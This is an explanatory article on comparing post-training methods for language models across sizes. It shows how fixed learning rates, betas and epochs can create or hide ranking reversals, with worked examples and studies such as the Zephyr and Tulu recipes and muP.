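# Fixed hyperparameters and false reversals when post-training methods are compared across model sizes

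## What are post-training reversals, and which settings stay fixed?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is the further training that turns it into something people can use as an assistant. Researchers usually compare post-training methods on small models, which cost little to train, and then check whether the ranking holds on larger ones. Sometimes the method that scores higher at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, written 7B) scores lower at 70 billion. Such a change in ranking with model size is called a reversal.

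A reversal may come from a real property of large models or from how the experimenter tuned the methods. Every training run depends on hyperparameters, or settings, chosen before it starts, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A configuration is one complete choice of the settings under study. Finding a good configuration takes many training runs, so researchers often search only at a small model size and use the best configuration they find at every other size. If the best settings differ between sizes, that configuration may suit one method and handicap the other on the large model.

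### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Preference optimization follows, using data that record which of two answers is better. Some developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model grades them, and training raises the probability of answers that receive high grades. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes all three stages. Its RL stage uses about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, chosen because a program can check the answers.

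The middle stage trains on preference pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023) built its pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers graded by GPT-4. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on such pairs. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then uses an RL algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), to raise the predicted reward.

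DPO and RL both need a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. After SFT, that copy already writes sensible answers. Comparing the model in training with this copy lets the experimenter measure and limit how far training moves it.

### What the settings do

Training proceeds in optimizer steps. Each step makes a small change to the model's parameters, calculated to reduce the error (the loss) on a batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples per step, and an epoch is one full pass through the data, so the number of steps equals examples times epochs divided by batch size. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained for one epoch on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a batch size of 128, which takes 469 steps. Tunstall and colleagues used the same method on roughly the same data, but ran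 three epochs with a batch size of 32, which takes nearly 6,000 steps, more than ten times as many.

The learning rate sets how large each update is. If it is too low, the model has hardly changed when the data run out, and a good method looks useless. If it is too high, updates overshoot, the loss fluctuates, and the model can lose abilities. Mahadik and colleagues tried five SFT learning rates on five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. The ranking of the moderate rates changed with model size, but the highest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, did badly at every size.

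A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction for each update, but it means fewer steps for a given number of epochs, so the model may be undertrained unless the learning rate rises to compensate. Too few epochs also leave the model undertrained, while too many can cause overfitting, where the model memorizes its training examples and stops improving on new ones. Tunstall and colleagues saw perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch of DPO, a classic sign of overfitting, but still got their best chat scores after three epochs. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, fewer epochs worked better. On an early checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with an average benchmark score of 55.7, three epochs of a length-normalized variant of DPO lowered the score to 53.4, while one epoch with every other listed setting the same raised it to 57.3.

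The remaining setting governs distance from the reference model. In RL it is the KL coefficient, which the literature often writes as β. The model maximizes

reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that the model writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the model gives the answer, divided by the probability the reference gives it. In *Tulu 3* a correct answer earns a reward of 10 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose training has moved the model to a divergence of 20. A coefficient of 0.05 then subtracts 1 point, a mild restraint. A coefficient of 0.5 subtracts 10, the whole value of a correct answer, and the model does best by staying close to where it started. With a coefficient near zero, nothing holds the model back from answers that collect reward and are bad in ways the grader misses.

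DPO has no separate penalty term. Its beta multiplies the preference margin, measured against the reference model, inside the loss. In practice, a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference. In the same *Tulu 3* experiments, with a fixed learning rate and three epochs, betas of 2, 5, 10 and 15 gave average scores of 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7. The score at the highest beta equals that of the checkpoint before preference training, as one would expect if the model had barely moved. These experiments used the length-normalized variant of DPO, which puts beta on a different scale. Ordinary DPO typically uses a beta of 0.1 or lower, so a beta value means little unless the loss is also named.

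Settings also interact, and their combined effect can be large. Mahadik and colleagues varied learning rate and beta together on the 4B Qwen3 model and rated the results in Elo points, which convert head-to-head win rates into a single score. The best configuration scored about 295 points above the worst, while the whole gain from DPO over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points. The worst configurations scored below that checkpoint.

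### Reversals, real and spurious

Reversals take two forms. In the first, two methods change rank between model sizes. For example, DPO might beat PPO at 7B but lose to it at 70B. In the second, a method scores higher than a baseline without it at one size and lower at another, as when preference optimization helps a small model but harms a large one.

A spurious reversal is one that disappears when each method is tuned at each size. A fixed-recipe comparison reuses one configuration for every method and size, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the reused settings. A tuned comparison can, because it gives every method its own search, with an equal budget, at every size, but it takes far more compute.

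A fixed beta could have produced a false reversal in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which used DPO with a beta of 0.05 to train Llama models at 8B and 70B. The 70B model collapsed when trained toward what the paper calls self-expression values, ending its answers by counting upward or repeating itself. The researchers raised beta to 0.2 for that run. If they had kept it at 0.05, their results would have suggested that DPO works at 8B but breaks a 70B model.

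Many studies fall between the two designs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes separate searches for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. But the three DPO search spaces, evidently listed in order of model size, contain 48, 32 and 4 configurations, and the last fixes beta at 0.1. The 7B model also trained for only one epoch, compared with five for the others, because computing power was limited. If a method did worse at 7B in such a setup, nobody could tell whether the cause was model size or the smaller search.

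Even a proper search can leave the best settings unknown. Which settings win can depend on the selection score, the measurement used to compare them. For the 4B Qwen3 model, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ did best on a group of fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning, while 4 × 10⁻⁷ did best on a group of chat tests. The second value was the lowest they had tried at this size. A winner at the edge of the tested range is called a boundary optimum, and the true best may lie outside that range.

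### Rank correlation and transfer regret

Two numbers describe how well configurations carry over from one size to another. Take three configurations that differ only in learning rate, and three models, with invented scores:

| Learning rate | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| Middle | 56 | 72 | 76 |
| High | 60 | 65 | 70 |

Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, compares the order of the configurations and ignores their scores. For *n* configurations without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a configuration's ranks on the two models. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order). From best to worst, the rates rank high, middle, low on the small model and middle, high, low on the medium model. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The order on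 the large model is the reverse of the order on the small one, so ρ = −1 for that pair.

Transfer regret measures how much performance is lost by using a configuration chosen on another model. It is the gap between the best score on the target model and the borrowed configuration's score, divided by the gap between the best and worst scores on that model. A regret of 0 means that the borrowed configuration is the best of those tested, and 1 means that it is the worst. Using the small model's best configuration, the high rate, on the medium model gives a regret of (72 − 65) / (72 − 64), or about 0.88. Using it on the large model gives 1. Using the medium model's best configuration on the small model gives only (60 − 56) / (60 − 50) = 0.4. Unlike rank correlation, regret can change when the source and target models are swapped.

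The medium model also shows why both correlation and regret are needed. Its correlation with the small model is positive, yet the configuration borrowed from the small model is nearly the worst available, because the two configurations that swap ranks are far apart in score. Mahadik and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Regret can also mislead because it is relative to the spread of scores, so a configuration can have a regret of 1 while trailing the best by a fraction of a point.

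### How the Zephyr recipe reached 70B

Researchers borrow settings despite the risk because tuning large models is expensive and because borrowing has worked. Mahadik and colleagues trained 17 DPO configurations at 14B, which took 2,809 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 AI chips. That is about 165 hours each, compared with roughly 23 hours each at 0.6B. Most recipes for 70B models come from teams that could afford only a few runs.

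The best-known case of fixed settings working across model sizes dates from 2023. The Zephyr recipe trained a 7B model using DPO with a learning rate of 5e-7, a batch size of 32, a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. Tunstall and colleagues listed as an open limitation that they did not know whether the method would scale to a model like Llama 2 70B. Within weeks, Ivison, Wang and colleagues applied the same settings to Llama 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). The largest of the resulting Tulu 2 models was, to their knowledge, the largest DPO model released at the time. They had halved the SFT learning rate for the 70B model, from 2e-5 to 1e-5, but they left the DPO rate unchanged and remarked that the settings "surprisingly" held up at every size.

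Nathan Lambert, a co-author of both papers, described the episode in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. The team copied the settings directly from Zephyr, and the first 70B run that converged also scored very well, which he called a first in his career. He attributed much of the success to the low learning rate of 5e-7, which is 600 times smaller than the 3e-4 many practitioners start from. He said the team made a single long run (several weeks by his account, about seven days according to the paper) and had no time for ablations, the controlled comparisons that would show which settings mattered. It kept the third epoch, which added little, "for mostly vibes reasons".

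Whether the recipe worked at 70B depends on the selection score. The table shows how much adding DPO to the SFT model changed each score. In AlpacaEval, a chat test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Change from DPO, in points | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
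| Average of all seven tests | +2.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Average without TydiQA | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.0 |

(The averages come from the individual scores that Ivison and colleagues published. Their own table gives +1.6 for the 7B average, which does not match those scores, but the sign is the same.)

The borrowed recipe worked for chat at all three sizes. But the overall average from the same runs shows a reversal of the second form, because DPO raises it at 7B, barely changes it at 13B and lowers it at 70B. The change of sign comes from one multilingual test, TydiQA. Without that test, the gain shrinks with size but stays positive. Ivison and colleagues blamed the TydiQA losses on training data that were mostly English. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the loss grows with size, and a different learning rate or beta at 70B might have reduced it. Because the experiment used only one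 configuration per size, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

*OLMo* (2024), the report on another open model from the Allen Institute, reused the recipe anyway. It lists the same DPO learning rate, beta and epoch count and cites the Tulu 2 paper for them. For Tulu 3, the institute's researchers tested several learning rates at 70B and chose 2e-7, but kept 5e-7 at 8B.

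## How can a fixed setting reverse a ranking?

A learning rate copied from a small model can reverse the ranking of two methods on a large model if it hurts the better method more than the weaker one, and the difference exceeds the better method's lead when both are well tuned.

### A simple model of mistuning

Suppose that a method's score on a model of a given size depends on the learning rate as follows:

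score = P − k(x − x*)²

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate, x* is the value of x that gives the method's best score, and P is that score, called the tuned score. The sensitivity, k, sets how quickly the score falls on either side of x*. Any tenfold change in the learning rate, such as from 4e-7 to 4e-6, is one unit of x, or one decade. A method with k = 5 loses 5 points when its learning rate is ten times too high or too low. If the learning rate is off by half a decade (a factor of about 3.2), the method loses a quarter as much, 1.25 points.

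The best evidence for this quadratic shape comes from pretraining. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), quadratic curves fitted to validation loss consistently explained more than 99.5% of its variation across learning rates. Mahadik and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to DPO scores, with learning rate and beta both on logarithmic scales. Beta adds its own squared term and an interaction with learning rate, so a shared beta can reverse a ranking just as a shared learning rate can.

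The parabola is only an approximation. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), loss rose faster when the rate was too low than when it was too high, and a cubic curve fitted better than a parabola. In *Dobb* (2026), a paper on an optimizer, the parabola held only within about a factor of two of the best rate. Very high rates can make training unstable, which raises the loss far more than a parabola predicts. The example below uses a factor of ten to keep the arithmetic easy, which is well outside the range where the fit in *Dobb* held.

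### A worked example

Take two methods, A and B, with these properties:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned score, small model | 50 | 52 |
| Tuned score, large model | 60 | 62 |
| Sensitivity k | 5 | 10 |
| Best learning rate, small model | 4e-6 | 4e-6 |
| Best learning rate, large model | 4e-7 | 4e-7 |

With tuning at each size, B leads by 2 points on both models, so there is no reversal. Suppose instead that an experimenter tunes only on the small model, finds a rate of 4e-6, and uses it for both models. On the small model, A still scores 50 and B 52. On the large model, the rate is ten times too high, which lowers A's score by 5 points to 55 and B's by 10 to 52. The experimenter reports these scores accurately and concludes that B is better for small models and A for large ones.

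The scores and sensitivities in this example are made up, so they are not evidence about real models. The two learning rates come from Mahadik and colleagues, who found them to be the best of the rates they tested for their 0.6B and 14B models, averaged over all eleven tests.

### The flip condition

Let d be the distance, in decades, between the shared learning rate and the best rate on the large model. If d is the same for both methods, A's lead at the shared rate is

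(P_A − k_A d²) − (P_B − k_B d²) = (k_B − k_A)d² − (P_B − P_A)

A therefore overtakes B when

(k_B − k_A)d² > P_B − P_A

In the example, this condition becomes 5d² > 2, so d must exceed about 0.63 decades, or a factor of 4.3. The table shows the large model's scores at different learning rates.

| Learning rate | Multiple of best rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e-7 | 1 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| 8e-7 | 2 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
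| 1.7e-6 | 4.3 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| 4e-6 | 10 | 55.0 | 52.0 |

The Tulu 3 team chose DPO learning rates for its 8B and 70B models that differ by a factor of 2.5. A mismatch of that size would cut B's lead from 2 points to 1.2 but would not reverse the ranking.

When d is the same for both methods, the wrong rate can reverse the ranking only if the better method is more sensitive. If A and B were equally sensitive, the wrong rate would lower both scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. If the better method were less sensitive, the wrong rate would widen its lead.

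Small gaps between tuned methods are easy to reverse. If the gap were 0.5 points instead of 2, a learning rate 2.1 times too high would be enough to reverse the ranking. Small gaps are also common. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared nine variants of LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, with the original. All the methods peaked within 1–2% of each other once their learning rates were tuned.

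Reusing a learning rate tuned at another model size can also do more harm in larger models. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports pretraining runs in which raising the learning rate from its best value to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 in an 8-layer model and by 0.098 in a 20-layer model. The best rate fell as the researchers added layers, so 0.020 was further from it in the deeper model. That alone would make the loss increase larger, even without the sharper loss curve that the researchers inferred at greater depth.

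Someone who can do only one run on the large model, and has only the rate 4e-6 to go on, will get a better model from A, as the fixed-recipe result suggests. But that result is wrong about which method is better for large models when both are tuned.

### How a fixed setting can hide a real reversal

A fixed setting can also hide a real reversal. In a second example, the small model's scores are the same, but the tuned scores on the large model are 64 for A and 62 for B, so B is better on the small model and A is better on the large one. The shared rate of 4e-6 is still B's best rate on the large model, but A's best rate has moved to 4e-7. At the shared rate, B still scores 62, while A is trained at ten times its best rate, loses 5 points and scores 59. B leads at both sizes, so the study reports a stable ranking.

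When the two methods' best rates differ, each method needs its own distance, d_A or d_B. A leads at the shared rate only if

P_A − k_A d_A² > P_B − k_B d_B²

In this case, running A only 0.63 decades from its best rate is enough to hide the real reversal. So under a fixed recipe, a ranking that stays the same across model sizes is no more reliable than one that changes.

### Other routes to a false reversal

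The best learning rate can change more with model size for one method than for another, so a rate that suits both methods on a small model may suit only one of them on a large model. The hypersphere paper gives an example from pretraining, comparing models of 8 to 24 layers trained with and without Depth-μP, a rule that lowers the learning rate automatically as layers are added. The best starting rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with the rule, while it fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without it as depth increased. Tuned models reached similar losses either way, so if someone used 0.016 throughout, any advantage for Depth-μP in the deepest models would come from mistuning the models without it.

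In the same paper, the researchers compared MuonH, a newer optimizer, with Muon, an established one, after tuning each once on the smallest model. The Muon baseline had its own rules for adjusting settings with model size. When MuonH kept its small-model learning rate, Muon needed only 70% as much computing power to match it at the largest size. When MuonH instead used a set of scaling rules that included the learning rate, the ranking reversed, and Muon needed 1.58 times as much computing power as MuonH. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, dealt with this problem by fitting a separate rule for how each optimizer's best learning rate changes as models grow.

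Sometimes no single learning rate suits both methods at any model size. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. A rate halfway between the two on a log scale would be nearly six times too low for LoRA and nearly six times too high for full fine-tuning.

**Unequal tuning effort.** Suppose that, in the worked example, A gets a fine search on the large model and reaches 60, while B gets a coarse search with learning rates a factor of ten apart. B's best rate could then lie half a decade from the nearest one tested, which would lower its score by 2.5 points to 59.5, just behind A. If B had received a fine search on the small model, this would look like a reversal. Search budgets often shrink as models grow, as in the study of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 described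 earlier.

Giving each method the same number of trials helps, but the choice of search space still matters. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) tuned one optimizer, AdamW, over a narrow range of settings and a broader range that contained it. With enough trials the broader range can't do worse, but with a limited number either may do better. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes the tuning budget part of the comparison, because a method that works well with many different settings will give good results after only a few trials. That is an advantage for someone with little computing power, but it may disappear when both methods get a thorough search.

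Even if each method gets its own careful search with the same budget, the ranking can reverse when the search range leaves out the best value. Suppose the lowest learning rate tested for both methods on the large model is 2e-6, five times the best one. Both searches will select 2e-6, where A scores 57.6 and B scores 57.1, so the ranking reverses. Both selected values are at the edge of the search range, which is the warning sign.

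Leaving a setting at its default is the same as searching a range with one value in it. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated an earlier comparison in which Adam and RMSProp had done worse than simpler optimizers. The earlier study had tuned only the learning rate and its decay. When Choi and colleagues also tuned momentum and epsilon (a small constant that most people leave at its default), all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. Across four tasks, the best epsilon values spanned ten orders of magnitude. Choi and colleagues also warned against giving every method the same search range, because settings with the same name can have different units. The same problem arises with beta, which has different units in ordinary and length-normalized DPO.

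The random seed controls chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers reran the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote, which leaves out differences between training runs.

This noise may also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the standard deviation of DPO's score on grade-school math problems across seeds was 0.61 points at 1.5B and 2.01 points at 3B, although the second figure comes from only two seeds. Suppose that both methods in a comparison vary this much, that the variation follows a normal distribution, and that B is truly 2 points better at both sizes. With one run per method at each size, A would come out ahead about 1% of the time at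 1.5B and about 24% of the time at 3B, so roughly one study in four would report a reversal caused by chance alone.

Noise also affects which configuration a search selects. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) repeated the whole tuning process with new seeds and found that the selected settings and the ranking of optimizers could change. Mahadik and colleagues trained each DPO configuration with only one seed, so their results can't show how often new seeds would change which configurations they selected.

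### When is a shared setting harmless?

A shared setting does not reverse a ranking when the losses it causes, k_A d_A² and k_B d_B², are close to each other or small compared with the tuned gap. The simplest case is when the best value is the same at every model size. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best learning rate for LoRA was 1e-3 for every model from 0.6B to 32B, so copying it from one size to another caused no loss in that study.

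A shift in the best learning rate may also do little harm if the loss curve is flat near it. In *Dobb*, a rate off by a factor of 1.4 raised the loss by about 0.002, less than the noise between seeds (0.003). A factor of two raised it by 0.009. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) describes a wider flat region, where the loss changed little over a several-fold range of learning rates. Flat curves also make the tuned score easier to estimate than the best rate. In the hypersphere study, estimates from only three points of an eight-point sweep were off by 3.7–8.1% for the best rate but by at most 0.14% for the best loss. A fair comparison therefore needs a learning rate near the best one for each method, not the exact optimum.

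Some post-training results also change little with the hyperparameters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing the DPO learning rate or beta made only a modest difference to how well a small model detected paraphrases. That task has a correct label for each example, and DPO started from a strong model. DPO results can vary more, as the wide Elo spread at 4B showed.

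A shared setting can hurt a method that tolerates a range of values at each model size if the best value changes a lot between sizes. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DQN, an RL algorithm, tolerated a range of step sizes on each of two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Puddle World, but very few step sizes worked well on both. The same can happen across model sizes. In the worked example, B loses only 0.9 points when its learning rate is twice the best value, which might pass for noise. A researcher who tested only that far would conclude that B tolerates a shared learning rate, but B loses 10 points at the rate copied from the small model.

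## Does the best supervised fine-tuning recipe change with model size?

Theory developed for pretraining predicts that the best learning rate falls as models grow. Measurements of supervised fine-tuning show a smaller decrease or none. Two companies that have published formulas for the best rate disagree about how much it depends on the model family.

### Why wider and deeper models need smaller steps

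A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. The length of the list is the model's width, or hidden size, and the number of layers is its depth. Larger models are usually wider and deeper.

Most developers train with Adam or with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is large or small. Each output of a hidden layer of width n is a sum of n terms, one per input. If the inputs are about 1 in size and every weight change pushes the output in the same direction, the output shifts by about n × η. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the shift is 0.01 at a width of 1,000 and 0.04 at a width of 4,000, so the wider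 layer needs a quarter of the learning rate to get the same shift.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) use this argument to explain why the learning rate for hidden layers should be proportional to 1/n. The argument doesn't apply to the embedding layer, which looks up one row of numbers for each token, or to LayerNorm, which rescales each number separately. Neither adds up terms across the width, so one rate can suit them at any width.

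Depth causes a similar problem, because every layer adds its output to the same running sum. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) shrink each layer's contribution as depth grows. When a model is four times as deep, the strongest shrinking they considered multiplies each contribution by a quarter and leaves the learning rate unchanged. The weakest halves both each contribution and the hidden layers' learning rate. The best base learning rate carried over between depths in both versions.

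### What muP rescales

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, applies the width argument as a set of rules for how starting weights, learning rates and other multipliers change as a model grows. Under muP, the numbers that pass between layers stay about the same size at every width, and so do the changes that training makes to them. If those changes shrink too fast with width, a very wide network hardly alters its internal representations. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) calls this the lazy regime. If the changes grow with width, training becomes unstable.

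Kalra and Barkeshli compare muP with standard parametrization, which uses one learning rate for every layer. In their version of standard parametrization, that rate already falls as 1/n, where n is the network's width.

| | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n |
| Learning rate, embedding layer | ∝ 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate, LayerNorm | ∝ 1/n | constant |
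| Variance of the last layer's starting weights | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n² |
| Divisor for attention scores (d = size of an attention head) | √d | d |

The experimenter still chooses one base learning rate, and muP's rules convert it into a rate for each layer. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between muP and the standard version and found that the embedding learning rate accounts for nearly all of muP's advantage under AdamW. Raising only that rate in the standard version matched muP's results, and lowering it in muP made training unstable again.

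### What muP guarantees for pretraining

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines learning-rate transfer as the best learning rate approaching a positive constant as network width grows. Beyond some width, the best base rate then hardly changes, so an experimenter can find it on a narrow model and reuse it on a much wider one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) had already shown this in experiments, where the best rate for a network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192 under μP but not under standard parametrization. The 2025 paper gave the first formal proof for networks with several layers.

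The guarantee applies to very wide models, and in real ones the best learning rate can still change with width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the best muP rate rose steadily with width for some newer optimizers, although a rate copied under muP still did better than one copied under standard parametrization. According to *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), developers had adopted muP for tuning without showing that it preserved the best rate at around 10 billion parameters.

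Kalra and Barkeshli add that the theory assumes few training steps relative to the width, a dataset that stays the same size as the model grows, and updates that fully align with the inputs they act on. Practical pretraining violates these assumptions, but transfer still works fairly well, so they looked for another explanation and found it in the embedding learning rate.

muP by itself says nothing about batch size or the length of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best rate did not carry over when they changed either, unless they also rescaled it. Their rule multiplies the rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, so a batch four times as large doubles the rate. It divides the rate by the square root of the increase in training data. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube root for longer training instead. For a run eight times as long, the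 first rule cuts the rate by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 2. Weight decay matters too, since *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cites findings that muP transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust it.

Changing a model's depth can also prevent a learning rate from transferring. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which trained image classifiers, a learning rate copied under muP worked across widths but left a much deeper model undertrained. This is consistent with the original muP theory, which covers only width.

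### Why the guarantee need not cover fine-tuning

muP assumes that training starts from random weights whose variance follows its rules. Fine-tuning starts from a finished checkpoint. The experimenter can't choose its starting weights and inherits whatever rules its developer followed, and the models in a released family may differ in more than width.

The best fine-tuning rate may depend on forgetting as well as stability. In pretraining, the network builds its representations from scratch, and larger updates help until training becomes unstable. A pretrained model already has most of what the task requires, and large updates can erase it. The best fine-tuning rate could therefore be the one at which the model learns the task without forgetting too much, and the 1/n argument doesn't predict how that rate should change with width.

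The data differ as well. The original muP method tunes the small model on the same data as the large one, and *Weight Scale Rebalancing* repeats the muP paper's warning that copied settings may not hold across datasets. Fine-tuning tasks vary more than pretraining corpora do.

One of the theory's assumptions, that the model is wide and training takes few steps, fits fine-tuning better than pretraining. A fine-tuning run may take only a few hundred steps on a model with a width in the thousands. But Kalra and Barkeshli tested only pretraining, as did Mlodozeniec and colleagues, so their results can't settle whether the 1/n rule holds for fine-tuning.

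### The Baseten sweep

The most direct evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by researchers at Baseten, a company that sells model-training tools. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) on models from 0.6B to 32B parameters.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. If W is an original weight matrix, the model uses W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are the trained matrices, the rank r sets how small they are, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-64 LoRA adapter has about 524,000, or 3% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original checkpoint at the first step.

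The researchers used six Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B) and three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B). Their four datasets, labeled support, leasing, security and docs, came from customers' tasks. Another model had drafted the answers and revised them until they passed an evaluation built with the customer. Each run trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch.

For LoRA, with a rank of 64 and an α of 32, they tested five learning rates from 3e-5 to 3e-3 at batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64. For full fine-tuning, they tested four learning rates from 3e-6 to 1e-4 at batch sizes of 16 and 64. The full grid had 1,008 runs. They chose the best learning rates by validation loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to held-out answers. A loss 0.01 nats lower means the model gives each correct token about 1% more probability on average.

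They then fitted this formula in each family:

learning rate = C × M × (2000 / hidden size)^(p + q)

C sets the overall level. M is a multiplier for LoRA and q is an extra exponent for LoRA. For full fine-tuning, M is 1 and q is 0. An exponent of 0 means the best rate doesn't change with width. An exponent of 1, which the argument about hidden layers predicts, means the best rate halves when the width doubles.

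LoRA's best learning rate was 1e-3 at every size, and its fitted exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both families. Using 1e-3 for every model was less than 0.01 nats worse than tuning each case separately.

Full fine-tuning did best at learning rates near 3e-5. The estimated exponent for how fast the best rate falls with n was 0.27 for Qwen (95% interval 0.00 to 0.75) and 0.00 for Llama (0.00 to 0.97). These intervals are so wide that the best rate could be constant or, for Llama, fall almost as fast as 1/n. The study's evidence for a constant rate is therefore much stronger for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

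Even the LoRA result is approximate, because neighboring learning rates in the grid differ by a factor of about three. If the true best rate fell from 1.4e-3 on the smallest model to 7e-4 on the largest, 1e-3 would still be the closest tested rate for both. The small increase in loss from using 1e-3 on every model is stronger evidence than the location of the best rate, because it shows that any such drift matters little.

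The highest safe learning rate did change with size. All 38 runs that failed to beat the untrained model used LoRA at 3e-3. Most were on the largest models, and they included all 16 runs of the 8B Llama model at that rate. The researchers attributed this pattern to larger models having lower best rates, but that seems inconsistent with their own finding for LoRA. The results fit better with a best rate that stays roughly constant while the rate at which training becomes unstable falls toward it. An experimenter who used 3e-3 at every size could conclude that LoRA stops working on larger models.

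The researchers also applied the settings to larger models that they had left out of the fit, all of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On a 30B model, 1e-3 was the best LoRA learning rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. On an 80B model, they first ran full fine-tuning at 1e-4, about 2.6 times the rate that their formula recommended. After they lowered the rate to 4e-5, the loss from full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's. The first runs alone would have made full fine-tuning look worse at 80B than it was.

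The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA is small at every size. Full fine-tuning reached the same or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. With one default learning rate for each method, its average advantage shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B. But using the default instead of the best tested rate raised full fine-tuning's loss by 0.0048 nats on average, which is more than its lead at 32B. It raised LoRA's loss by only 0.0008. A shared recipe can therefore be good enough for building a product but too crude for ranking these two methods.

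The best learning rate for full fine-tuning varied at least as much with the dataset as with model size. Datasets with more tokens per example had higher best rates, which varied across the four datasets by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning and 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA. The fitted Qwen exponent of 0.27 implies a change by a factor of about 1.5 when model width quadruples. If a comparison across sizes also changes the data, an effect of the data can therefore look like an effect of size.

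### The Tinker formula

Thinking Machines, another AI company, sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Its documentation page, Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, recommends

learning rate = 5e-5 × M × (2000 / hidden size)^P

with M = 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The form is the same as Baseten's because the Baseten researchers copied it. The difference is in the fitted exponents.

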